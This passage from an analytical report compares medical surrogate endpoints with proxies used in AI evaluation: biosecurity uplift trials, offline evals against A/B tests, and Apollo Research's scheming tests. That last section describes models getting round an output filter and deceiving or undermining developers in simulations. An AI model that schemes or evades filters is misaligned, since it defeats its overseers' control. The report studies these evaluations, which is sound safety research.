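This is the closest medical precedent for provisionally relying on an AI hazard proxy, but it depends on a later trial that can measure the outcome.

The initial evidence is often limited. Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, examined 102 cancer approvals that the FDA later converted to full approval. For 84% of them, the main measure in the initial trial was the response rate, the share of patients whose cancer shrank or disappeared. In 69%, the trial had no comparison group, and the median trial had 143 patients. A trial without a comparison group can show that a drug shrinks tumours, since tumours seldom shrink on their own, but it can't show whether patients live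 longer than they would have without the drug.

### HIV viral load

HIV drugs are the programme's main success. The early surrogate, the CD4 count, matched the clinical result in only about half of the trials that Fleming and DeMets reviewed. By the mid-1990s researchers could also measure viral load, the amount of the virus's RNA in the blood. Viral load was a more promising surrogate because the virus causes the disease and the drugs work by stopping it from multiplying.

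In 1996 the FDA gave accelerated approval, based on surrogates, to indinavir, one of a new class of drugs called protease inhibitors. In a trial published the following year, 1,156 patients took two older drugs, with or without indinavir. Over a median of 38 weeks, 6% of the patients on indinavir developed AIDS or died, compared with 11% of the others. Patients who received the drug early had benefited from the FDA's decision not to wait.

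Analyses of several trials then linked larger and longer falls in viral load to less AIDS and fewer deaths. The FDA began accepting viral suppression at 24 weeks for accelerated approval and at 48 weeks for traditional approval. The table now lists undetectable viral load as a surrogate for traditional approval, so it has moved from the middle grade to the highest.

The accepted endpoint still depends on the patients and the drug's purpose. For patients who have already taken many HIV drugs, and whose virus may resist most of them, the FDA accepts a fall in viral load of more than 0.5 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or about two thirds. In trials of drugs that prevent infection, participants have no virus to measure at the start, so the table lists HIV antibodies instead.

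HIV had advantages for validating a surrogate that few diseases share. Untreated patients became ill quickly, so a trial could count deaths within a year, and researchers soon had several classes of drug to compare. Even so, measuring viral load doesn't detect a drug's side effects.

### What became of the cancer approvals

Most accelerated approvals in recent years have been for cancer drugs. Three reviews have followed them up, including one by Ian Liu and colleagues, summarized by the American Association for Cancer Research in *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024), and one by Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (2025). An approval here means permission to sell a drug for one use, so one drug can have several approvals.

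| Review | Approvals | Converted | Withdrawn | Undecided | Evidence that patients benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tibau and colleagues | 166, from 1992 to 2022 | 61% | 18% | 20% | A third of converted approvals: longer survival |
| AACR | 46, from 2013 to 2017 | 63% | 22% | 15% | 43% of all: longer survival or better quality of life |
| Naci and colleagues | 90, from 2012 to 2020 | 57% | 18% | 26% | 30% of all: longer survival |

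The three reviews cover many of the same drugs, so their findings are not independent. In all three, the FDA converted many approvals without evidence of longer survival. Of the 51 conversions that Naci and colleagues studied, 25 had such evidence, and the FDA based the other 26 on surrogates.

This happens because a confirmatory trial may itself measure a surrogate. The AACR summary reports that, of 48 conversions between 2013 and 2023, 40% relied on overall survival, 44% on progression-free survival, and most of the rest on tumour response. In one case the FDA converted the approval after a negative trial.

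Confirming one surrogate with another can repeat the original mistake, because two surrogates can correlate closely while neither reliably predicts survival, as in the breast cancer trials. A company could therefore win accelerated approval on response rate, confirm it with progression-free survival, and never show that the drug helped anyone live longer. After conversion to regular approval, it is also harder for the regulator to make the company finish its trials or to withdraw the drug.

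Some of the other drugs may still be useful. For 33 of the 90 approvals in the Naci review, the effect on survival was unknown, often because the trial had no comparison group or hadn't run long enough. Patients in a comparison group may also switch to the new drug when their cancer grows, which can hide a real survival benefit. A drug may also be worth taking because it relieves symptoms. Tibau and colleagues found quality-of-life results for only 35 of the 102 confirmatory trials, and 14 of those 35 showed an improvement.

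### Late trials and the 2022 law

A confirmatory trial protects patients only if the company finishes it. *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, from the US health department's Office of Inspector General, examined 278 accelerated approvals. About a third had incomplete trials, and about a third of those trials were past their original completion dates, so a little over a tenth of all the approvals had an overdue trial. Many of the other incomplete trials belonged to recent approvals and weren't yet due. Medical Economics reports that four companies were more than five years behind schedule.

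Companies have a reason to be slow in completing confirmatory trials, because they can sell the drug in the meantime and a failed trial could end those sales. Recruiting patients can also become difficult, since few people want to risk being assigned to a comparison group when their doctor can prescribe the drug.

In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval, or within a set time afterwards. The law also requires companies to report on their progress every six months and lets the FDA withdraw an approval more quickly. Under draft guidance the agency issued in January 2025, a trial would need a realistic completion date, credible plans for meeting it, and patients already enrolling to count as under way.

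Past approvals suggest that this could help. Tibau and colleagues found that conversion took a median of 2.8 years when the confirmatory trial had begun by the time of approval, compared with 5.6 years when it had not. Companies may start trials sooner for drugs they believe in, which could explain part of the difference. The sample ends in 2022, so it can't show what the law has achieved. The new powers over timing also don't specify what a confirmatory trial should measure, and a trial that starts on time but measures progression-free survival still leaves the effect on overall survival uncertain.

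### Aducanumab

The most bitter dispute over the words "reasonably likely" concerned aducanumab, a drug that removes plaques of a protein called amyloid from the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen, its maker, ran two large trials and stopped both in 2019 because an interim analysis suggested that they would fail. The company then analysed the complete data and found that the drug had reduced amyloid in both trials, but that patients on the high dose had declined more slowly than those on placebo in only one.

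In November 2020 the FDA asked its outside advisers whether the clinical results showed that the drug worked. None of the 11 said they did. The agency had not asked them to judge amyloid as a surrogate. In June 2021 it granted accelerated approval because it judged that reducing amyloid was reasonably likely to help patients. Three of the advisers resigned.

The decision had a respectable biological basis. Plaques appear years before symptoms, and some rare mutations that increase amyloid cause Alzheimer's at an early age. Critics pointed out that several earlier drugs aimed at amyloid had failed to slow the disease and that, according to the Federation of American Scientists, the FDA's own statisticians found no association in the aducanumab trials between changes in amyloid and changes in patients' condition. Supporters could reply that many of the earlier drugs had removed too little amyloid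 to properly test whether removing it slows the disease.

The two sides disagreed mainly about what kind of evidence should count. A reviewer who starts from the biology may find it reasonably likely that removing a cause of the disease slows it, while one who starts from the trial results sees that the drug lowered the surrogate in two trials but appeared to help patients in only one. The law doesn't specify which kind of evidence should prevail, or whether "reasonably likely" means a probability of 30% or 70%.

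Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, limited its coverage of such drugs to patients in approved studies. Biogen abandoned aducanumab in 2024 without completing the confirmatory trial, so nobody will learn whether the FDA was right about it. Lecanemab, which also clears amyloid, slowed decline by 0.45 points on an 18-point scale over 18 months in a large trial, and the FDA converted its accelerated approval to full approval in 2023. Doctors disagree about whether patients would notice such a small difference. The result makes the FDA's prediction about amyloid look better than it did in 2021, but it can't show that the evidence at the time was good enough.

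Aducanumab was unusual. In January 2025, HHS OIG reported on a review of 24 accelerated approvals and raised concerns about three, all of which the FDA had granted despite objections from its own reviewers or advisers. Policy & Medicine (2025) identifies the three as aducanumab, Makena and eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, and notes that the FDA handled the other 21 consistently. However, OIG was judging procedure, and the FDA could have followed a consistent procedure and still accepted a poor surrogate.

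Eteplirsen is arguably the more worrying case, because it shows that one doubtful decision about a surrogate can become the precedent for several more. The FDA approved it in 2016 because it slightly increased dystrophin, a muscle protein that patients lack. The agency then approved three similar drugs on the same surrogate, while eteplirsen's confirmatory trial ran late.

### Do surrogates bring good drugs sooner?

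Defenders of accelerated approval argue that it gives patients effective drugs years earlier. Tibau and colleagues put the gain at about three years. The Institute for Progress adds that shorter trials encourage companies to develop drugs they would otherwise ignore, and cites an estimate that research spending rises by 7 to 23% for each year cut from the delay before a drug reaches the market. That estimate relies heavily on comparisons between kinds of cancer, which differ in more than trial length.

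The best test of the first claim comes from Naci and colleagues, who combined trial results with records of how many Medicare patients took each drug before conversion or withdrawal. They estimated that early access gave about 179,000 patients a total of 76,164 extra years of life. The average gain of about five months per patient is substantial but misleading, because three approvals, all for melanoma or lung cancer, produced 68% of the total. Forty-one of the 90 approvals produced no gain, and four appeared to shorten lives.

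Among the breast cancer approvals, drugs with a survival benefit were under accelerated approval for an average of 16 months before a final decision, compared with 36 months for those without one. Patients therefore had longer early access to the drugs without a survival benefit. Medicare spent an additional $20.1 billion on early access, or about $263,000 per year of life gained.

The main analysis behind these figures assumed that drugs without survival data produced no gain, which may understate the benefit, and that without the programme each drug would have arrived only when the FDA made its final decision. The defenders are right that surrogates have brought some excellent drugs to patients early, but their case is weaker if they mean that this usually happens.

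The record supports critics' claim that the FDA accepts weak surrogates better than their claim that it seldom checks them. The Federation of American Scientists cites a review of 15 validation studies that the FDA conducted for cancer drugs, only one of which found a strong correlation between the surrogate and overall survival. But the FDA had made a final decision on about 80% of the cancer approvals from 1992 to 2022, and withdrew 18% of them. The median time to withdrawal also fell from 9.9 to 3.6 years between 2013 and 2017, according to the AACR summary. The larger problem is that the FDA often uses another surrogate to check these drugs.

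The criticism applies more strongly to traditional approvals, which don't have the same requirement for a confirmatory trial. *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*, a 2026 report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, describes a study of two decades of cancer drug approvals for adults. Most were regular approvals that extended an existing drug to new uses based on a surrogate. If the FDA had granted bevacizumab regular approval for breast cancer at the start, the drug might well have stayed on the market for that use.

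A new surrogate can face a much harder test than an established one. The FDA has a separate programme to qualify surrogates for any company to use in a stated context, and it expects a meta-analysis that demonstrates trial-level surrogacy. Researchers had decades of trials to draw on when they began the application for bone density in 2013, but the FDA did not qualify the measure until December 2025. Only four other surrogates were then going through the programme, according to the Institute for Progress, which complains that older surrogates stay in use by precedent while new ones wait for years. Re-examining the older surrogates by the same standard would be a sensible reform.

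The FDA still grants accelerated approval regularly. It granted one to a breast cancer treatment in September 2026, and in December The Cancer Letter's *FDA grants an accelerated approval to neladalkib for ALK+ NSCLC* (2026) reported another, for a form of lung cancer.

### What trial reports should disclose

Doctors and patients can take a surrogate's weakness into account only if they know that the trial used a surrogate. Many trial reports have not made this clear. Manyara and colleagues cite an analysis of trials published in 2005 and 2006, in which only 37 of the 109 reports with a surrogate as the main outcome discussed whether it was valid.

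They therefore led the development of two checklists, published in 2024 after a survey of researchers, regulators, patients and others in 30 countries. SPIRIT-Surrogate has nine items and covers the protocol, the plan that researchers write before a trial. CONSORT-Surrogate has eleven and covers the report of the results. It asks authors to:

- state in the abstract and introduction that the main outcome is a surrogate, and name the outcome it replaces;
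- explain why they used a surrogate, and give the evidence that it is valid for this treatment, disease and population, or admit that there is none;
- clarify whether they chose the number of patients so that the trial could detect an effect on the surrogate large enough to predict a benefit;
- report every component separately if the main outcome combines a surrogate with other events;
- discuss whether the trial was large and long enough to reveal harms;
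- describe any plans to test the effect on the outcome itself, and how other researchers can obtain the data if the trial measured both;
- report whether and how they told participants, before enrolment, that the trial would measure a surrogate.

To illustrate the second item, Manyara and colleagues wrote a sample paragraph for a trial of renal denervation, a procedure that destroys nerves near the kidneys to lower blood pressure. They cite the drug trials that support blood pressure as a surrogate, but acknowledge that researchers need more evidence before assuming the same for a procedure. The item on harms would have suited the early studies of encainide and flecainide.

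The checklists are recommendations, binding only where a journal or funder requires them. They cover disclosure rather than the strength of the evidence, so authors can comply fully by reporting that their surrogate is unvalidated. Some of this disclosure would still be new. Manyara and colleagues found no published trial report that properly described telling participants about the surrogate, so they adapted an example from a protocol.

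## Do AI hazard proxies predict results in more realistic tests?

Researchers cannot run a confirmatory trial of a biological hazard proxy, but they can compare the proxy with a more realistic test that is still harmless. For example, they can check whether AI that helps people answer questions about laboratory work also helps them do the work.

The studies by Zhang and colleagues and by Hong and colleagues are roughly comparable because both tested novices with and without leading language models from mid-2025. AI gave novices a large advantage in answering questions but no clear advantage in the laboratory.

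### Answering questions

Zhang and colleagues recruited 57 people for their eight task sets. Ten, mostly with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered the written questions that made up six of the sets. Each person alternated between working with and without AI, which accounts for differences in ability. The other 47, who had technical training and could program, typically attempted one longer coding problem each, either with or without AI.

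After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it. Zhang and colleagues call this a 4.16-fold improvement, but they label the confidence interval (2.63 to 6.87) as an odds ratio interval. An odds ratio compares the odds of a right answer, which are 1 to 19 at 5% accuracy and about 1 to 5 at 17%. Vaccaro and colleagues define uplift as the ratio of the two accuracies, which is about 3.5 here, smaller than 4.16 but still large.

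On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while expert virologists scored 22.2%. The novices had an advantage over the experts because they had up to 90 minutes per question, compared with 15 to 30 for the experts. The hundreds of answers to the written questions also came from just ten people, too few to show how much the benefit varies among novices in general.

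Even with AI, most of the answers were wrong, and participants often didn't realise it. When people with AI reported complete confidence in an answer, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for people without AI. A wrong answer lowers the score on a written test, but it can waste days of work in a laboratory.

AI gave no advantage on one of the eight task sets, a long virology problem on which participants averaged 53% with AI and 58% without. This problem was the closest in subject to the later laboratory trial, so the result may have been an early sign that the advantage would not carry over. But Zhang and colleagues had given both groups the key scientific paper, so participants did not have to search for it, a step AI might have helped with. They had also accidentally left a required part out of the instructions.

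### Working in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Most were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, but nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They worked in 39 four-hour sessions.

The researchers guarded against several sources of bias. They gave everyone the same four hours of training in using AI before assigning groups. They blocked AI tools on the internet group's devices, although four people in that group admitted using them occasionally. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. The researchers also used models without the usual safety filters, so refusals are unlikely to explain a poor result.

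*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, gives each task's success rate. The table compares these rates with those the researchers assumed when deciding how many people to recruit.

| Task | Assumed: internet | Assumed: AI | Observed: internet | Observed: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | – | – | 78% | 82% |
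| Cell culture (core) | 53% | 58% | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production (core) | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |
| RNA quantification | – | – | 7% | 10% |
| **All three core tasks** | **18.8%** | **40.4%** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The strongest evidence of a benefit was in cell culture, where the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of the AI group and 63% of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, a statistically significant difference. However, people decided how often to attend after they were assigned to groups, so randomisation does not fully protect this comparison from other differences between the groups. The researchers also did not correct for testing several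 tasks.

Cell culture had the largest gain in percentage points, and molecular cloning was the only task on which the AI group did worse. The researchers had expected AI to help most with cloning, which involves a lot of computer analysis, and least with cell culture, which depends on careful handling.

Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because a person who reaches a late step has usually completed all the earlier ones. In a statistical model that allowed for this, the probability that AI helped people to progress was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

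### What the trial can rule out

Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed all three core tasks. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The researchers had planned for dozens of people to finish, and with only nine they could learn little from the main comparison.

They calculated that, because so few people in the internet group succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a real benefit with an odds ratio of 2, which would mean a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. The result is therefore compatible with both no effect and a sizeable one.

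Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a model that allowed for differences in skill between people. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the true figure is above 1. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one. It also assumes that AI's effects on the different tasks are related, although AI seemed to help with cell culture and not with cloning.

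A factor of 1.42 on one task could compound, because an attacker would have to complete several tasks. If AI raised the success rate by that factor at each of three independent stages, the rate for the whole sequence would almost triple. However, the same model's estimate for the three core tasks in the trial was a factor of only 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

The trial does give strong evidence that the advantage Zhang and colleagues measured did not carry over in full. If it had, an odds ratio of 4.16 would have raised completion of the core tasks from 6.6% to about 23%, or about 17 people in the AI group, but only four succeeded. That 3.4-fold increase is also above the upper limit of the trial's confidence interval (2.62). The participants and tasks differed between the studies, so this is not an exact test, but results on the written questions clearly overestimated how much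 AI would help these novices in the laboratory.

One explanation is that novices don't know how to use AI well. They may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer, whereas experts write benchmark questions in precise technical language. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to analyse, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Luca Righetti, a senior author on the trial, writes for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that many participants may have been slow to learn how to use the models. If so, the trial understates what practised users could do.

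This is unlikely to be the whole explanation. People who used the models more did not do better at cell culture, the only task with enough successes to check. The participants in the Zhang study were also novices, but they gained a great deal. A more important difference may be that the Zhang participants could submit the AI's answer with little change, while participants in the laboratory had to act on it and then build on the result.

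### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

Whether newer models would change the result depends partly on why novices failed in the laboratory. Better advice may not help much if they lacked manual skill, but a better model could change the result if they failed because the advice was wrong.

The original analysis of molecular cloning seemed to show a lack of laboratory skill. Participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method for joining them, which they could do entirely on a computer. Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials, and the researchers judged that 56 of them had requested the right ones. Only 12 of those 56 succeeded, so the other 44 seemed to have known what to do but failed in the lab.

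Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked this against the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. They found that many participants had requested several pieces of DNA, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. The analysis was a joint project of the research institute RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation whose staff also worked on the Zhang study.

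| Stage of the cloning task (AI group) | Original count | Recount |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Chose the right pieces of DNA | 56 | 33 |
| Also chose a suitable method | Not counted | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |

Only 29 people had therefore reached the hands-on step correctly prepared. The success rate at that step was 12 out of 29 (41%), not 12 out of 56 (21%). In the conversations, the models had often given incorrect advice, which helps explain why so many people prepared badly.

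The 41% is probably too high an estimate for novices in general. As Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge, people who prepared badly might also have failed at the bench. Those who prepared well may have been more capable to begin with. Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 17 still failed, so the practical work was an obstacle even for them. The recount in the table covers only the AI group, so it can't show whether AI misled more people than internet searches did. The final success rates in cloning were almost the same in the two groups.

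Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with poorly written questions. They conclude that a new trial could find greater uplift, which is plausible and makes the 2025 result a poor guide to current models. But better advice only shows that the model has improved, and the contrast between the Zhang and Hong studies suggests that good results on a screen can overstate what people achieve in a laboratory.

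The recount also shows how a poor intermediate measure can mislead researchers. Hong and colleagues used the request for materials as a stand-in for knowing which materials to use, but participants could meet that standard by requesting a wide selection. As a result, the trial appeared to show that most failures happened at the bench, when many had happened earlier. To learn why a proxy failed, researchers need to record what participants did at each stage, not only whether they passed.

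Specialists disagree about how much non-experts' lack of laboratory experience protects the public. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes practical skill and "tacit knowledge", the know-how people gain by doing the work, as significant barriers for non-experts. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so biosecurity specialists may be relying too much on inexperience as a safeguard.

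The trial gives each side some support. More than half of the internet group managed cell culture, which many people expected to be difficult because scientists usually learn it from a mentor. But fewer than one in five people in either group succeeded at virus production, a later stage, even though the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials. Jia and colleagues are right that tacit knowledge is not a single barrier to every kind of laboratory work, but the remaining practical difficulties may still be large.

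A new trial with 2026 models could help settle the matter, but no hands-on trial of comparable size appears to have followed this one. According to METR, the 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and developers released four new leading models while it was running. Righetti proposes running such trials about twice a year. He adds that trials with experts would be harder because researchers would have to recruit whole teams and decide what counts as success in original research.

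### A pilot study at Los Alamos

A smaller laboratory study came before the Active Site results. For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States with no experience of laboratory biology. Five used only the internet, and five also used OpenAI's o1 model. Their task was to get harmless bacteria to produce a particular protein, which took about three days.

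On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI completed all three days, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four with AI and three without. The most direct measure, a final laboratory test for the protein itself, detected it in samples from three people with AI and two without.

Two of the seven people who appeared to finish had produced no detectable protein. The daily checks mainly showed that the bacteria had grown, which is necessary for producing the protein but doesn't guarantee it. Researchers who relied on those checks alone would have overestimated success in both groups.

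The staff also gave brief help to people who were stuck, which could have hidden a difference between the groups. Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge that the study was too small for statistical conclusions. They also argue that, because people and circumstances vary so much, studies of this kind should describe in detail how people use AI and where they go wrong rather than aim for statistical significance.

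They are right that detailed observation is valuable. In early sessions, for instance, a version of ChatGPT that could see and talk repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. The recount of the cloning task also depended on notebooks and conversations rather than a larger sample. But measuring how much AI changes the success rate still requires a comparison group and enough participants.

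### What forecasters expected

Before the results of the Active Site trial were known, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the results in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The table gives median forecasts for completing all three core tasks. The last column divides the AI figure by the internet figure.

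| Group | Internet | AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.25 |
| **Trial result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** | **0.79** |

The respondents clearly overestimated how often novices with AI would succeed. Their median forecast was 27%, but the observed rate was 5.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 13%. Their forecast of the uplift, a ratio of 2.25, may still be right, because it is within the trial's confidence interval. The virologists overestimated the success rates the most, yet the ratio between their two forecasts was the closest to the pooled estimate of 1.42. Judging how hard the work is may be a different skill from judging how much AI helps with it, although 17 virologists are too few to say much about virologists in general.

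Parry and colleagues also asked respondents to estimate the probability of the final outcome, a disease outbreak in 2028 that people cause by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%. They then asked respondents to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of people with AI and 5% of people without it completed the core tasks. With this fivefold uplift, the median roughly doubled to 0.7%. With a success rate of 50%, it rose to 1.3%.

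These answers are judgements, whereas medicine has trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome. The middle half of the original estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The doubling therefore suggests that informed people consider the laboratory trial relevant to the risk, but it doesn't measure how strongly the two are related.

A fivefold uplift might only double the risk because some of the outbreaks in the question would come from accidents in professional laboratories or attacks by experts, and helping novices would do little to change either.

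Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change is reasonable after a trial that ruled out very large effects but not moderate ones. The respondents also predicted that 7% of people with AI would succeed if the researchers repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. The recount by Rodriguez and colleagues, published after these predictions, might have led the respondents to expect faster improvement.

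### Early-warning tests for scheming

Outside biology, evaluators have also compared one kind of test with another. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, studies "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues a goal that its developers or users do not share. In May 2024, it built tests for two simpler abilities it considered necessary for scheming: reasoning about oneself and keeping track of what other people know. It hoped these "precursor" tests would give developers an early warning.

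In one precursor test, the model has to write an email containing a particular word, but a filter blocks the word. The model must notice that something is altering its output and remove the word from the filter's list. The scheming tests, which Apollo released that December, give a model a goal and let it discover that its developers or users want something else. Evaluators then check whether it deceives or undermines them. Each test had an easy, a medium and a hard version, with fewer hints in the harder ones.

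Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) reports how 22 models scored on precursor tests and scheming tests, with each test run 100 times per model. The precursor scores predicted the scheming scores only weakly to moderately, depending on the method of analysis. The easy versions of the precursor tests were somewhat useful, while the hard versions were uninformative or misleading.

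A developer would want to use such a test to rule out danger by finding a precursor score below which no model schemes much. Apollo Research tried 100 combinations of precursor and scheming thresholds for each level of difficulty. Some combinations missed few models, but often for a trivial reason, such as a scheming threshold so high that a model had to scheme in more than 85% of runs to count. More useful combinations missed models that did scheme.

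The hard versions were misleading because most of them depended on a single unexpected insight. For example, even a very capable model might never suspect that a filter was changing its words, and would then score zero. But a model can scheme in another situation without that insight. Scheming may well require reasoning about oneself, but it did not require passing the hard tests of that ability, so a low score was falsely reassuring.

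Another problem is that the two kinds of test may have measured different things. Precursor scores correlated strongly with a general measure of the models' ability (0.82), but scheming scores correlated less well (0.41). Apollo's explanation is that scheming tests measure inclination as well as ability. A model that can scheme may not do so, and a test of ability alone could not predict that. The weak relationship may therefore be partly due to a flaw in the scheming tests rather than in the precursors.

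Apollo calls the study a rough research note and warns against drawing broad conclusions from it. The scheming tests are also artificial, and nobody knows how well they predict a model's behaviour in ordinary use. Even so, the same organisation designed both sets of tests and ran them on the same models, which should have made it easier to predict one set of results from the other than to predict laboratory results from written biology questions. Apollo recommends that evaluators test the dangerous ability directly whenever they can. This is often possible for scheming, unlike for a biological attack, because a model can deceive a fictional company in a simulation without hurting anyone.

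## What happens when surrogate statistics are applied to AI evaluations?

Apollo Research could compare its scheming tests only with other tests. Companies that run AI products for the public can also compare their tests with what users do. Their standard method for observing users is the A/B test, a randomised experiment in which some users get a changed version of the product and the rest keep the old one. A/B tests take days or weeks, so developers first try most changes on an "eval", which is an offline test. A second language model, known as an AI judge, often grades the answers.

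Several researchers have used the theory of surrogate endpoints to work out when an eval can replace the experiment. The outcomes they study, clicks and solved customer complaints, are very different from catastrophes, but the researchers can compare AI test scores with real outcomes.

### Each product change as a trial

In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Mårten Schultzberg of Spotify treats each change to an AI product like a clinical trial in a meta-analysis. His running example is a customer-support agent. An AI judge checks whether the agent's replies solve a set of sample problems within company policy. The real outcome is whether a customer's problem stays solved for seven days, with no transfer to a human and no further contact. Each past change, such as a new prompt or model, is one data point, made up of its effect on the eval score and its effect on the outcome.

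People who call an eval "valid" may mean any of four things:

| Level | Claim |
|---|---|
| Output | The judge's verdicts on single answers match people's verdicts |
| Cross-system | The eval ranks different models in the same order as people do |
| Individual | Within one experiment, the score accounts for the change's whole effect on users' outcomes |
| Trial | Across many changes, the effect on the score predicts the effect on the outcome |

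Developers usually check the output and cross-system claims, but a decision to release a change depends on the trial-level claim. They can rarely check the individual-level claim, because eval scores come from answers to a fixed set of tasks while outcomes occur among customers, so no customer has both an eval score and an outcome.

Schultzberg uses two invented examples to prove that, of individual-level and trial-level surrogacy, one can hold without the other. In one example, every change raises the score by either 1 or 2 points, and within each experiment the score fully accounts for the change's effect on the outcome, as Prentice's central criterion requires. But the direction of the relationship between score and outcome differs between experiments. Whether the score rises by 1 point or 2, half the changes improve the outcome by 1 point and half worsen it by 1 point, so the size of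 the rise doesn't help predict whether a change is good.

In the other example, every change has the same effect on the score as on the outcome, so the eval perfectly predicts each change's effect on the outcome. Prentice's criterion still fails because each user's score is a noisy measurement, so knowing which version a user had helps predict that user's outcome even when the score is known.

### Ship, test or kill

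A developer can use a record of past changes to set a rule for new ones. Under Schultzberg's rule, the developer ships a change without an A/B test if, given its eval result, the probability that it improves the outcome is at least 90%. The developer drops the change if that probability is at most 10%, and runs an A/B test otherwise. The cut-off for shipping is a version of Burzykowski and Buyse's surrogate threshold effect.

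In his invented figures for the support agent, the average change raises the eval score by 0.5 percentage points and the share of solved problems by 0.05 points. Each additional point on the eval predicts a further gain of about 0.09 points in the share of solved problems. A change that raises the eval score by 2.94 points should therefore raise that share by about 0.28 points. The standard deviation around that prediction is about 0.22 points, which leaves a 10% chance that the true effect is zero or negative. So the developer ships changes that raise the eval score by more than 2.94 points, rejects those that lower it by more than 3.02, and tests the rest.

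This rule approves 14% of changes for release and rejects 6% without an A/B test. The other 80% still need one, even though the true trial-level R² in the example is 0.6. With an R² of 0.3, the rule would approve fewer than 3%.

The cut-offs also depend on having enough past changes to estimate the relationship. In simulations with a 5% limit on bad releases, the rule exceeded this limit in 20% of runs with 100 past changes and 6% of runs with 400, but few product teams have records of 400 changes.

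### Correcting for noise

A launch record contains estimates of each change's effects, and errors in those estimates can make a good eval look poor. The reliability of a set of estimates is the share of their variation that reflects real differences between the changes. In the support-agent example, the eval effects have a true variance of 4 and an error variance of 1, so their reliability is 4/5, or 0.8. The outcome effects have a true variance of 0.09 and an equal error variance, so their reliability is 0.5. The R² that the developer observes is the true one multiplied by both reliabilities:

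0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24.

A developer who relied on the uncorrected 0.24 might abandon a useful eval. Developers can correct it by subtracting the error variances from the observed variances. They can usually estimate the error variances from the number of tasks and users. The squared covariance between the two effects is 0.216, and unrelated errors don't change it. Dividing by the observed variances gives 0.216 / (5 × 0.18) = 0.24, and dividing by the corrected ones gives 0.216 / (4 × 0.09) = 0.6.

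The correction can also mislead if the errors in the eval score and the outcome are correlated, as they may be when a developer computes both from the same user sessions. If that correlation is 0.5, a true R² of 0.6 looks like 0.98, and the share of bad releases rises above the 10% limit. Burzykowski and colleagues suspected the same problem in an earlier analysis of breast cancer trials.

Subtracting variances doesn't remove bias in the judge. If an AI judge is equally accurate on the old and new versions, its mistakes only shrink the measured effects. But suppose it recognises 90% of good answers from the old version and 87% of good answers from the new one, perhaps because the new version writes in an unfamiliar style. In Schultzberg's example, a real improvement of 2 points then appears as a decline of 0.25 points. Running more tasks makes this estimate more precise but doesn't correct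 it. To find the bias, developers need people to label answers from both versions.

Combining different kinds of change can also make an eval look more predictive than it is. Suppose model replacements tend to raise both the score and the outcome, while small prompt edits tend to lower both. Even if the eval has an R² of zero within each kind, the pooled R² can be 0.81, because the eval distinguishes only replacements from edits. Comparing benchmark scores across very different models is an extreme case. A benchmark may separate weak models from strong ones without showing whether a particular modification made one model better or worse.

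### Two sets of real experiments

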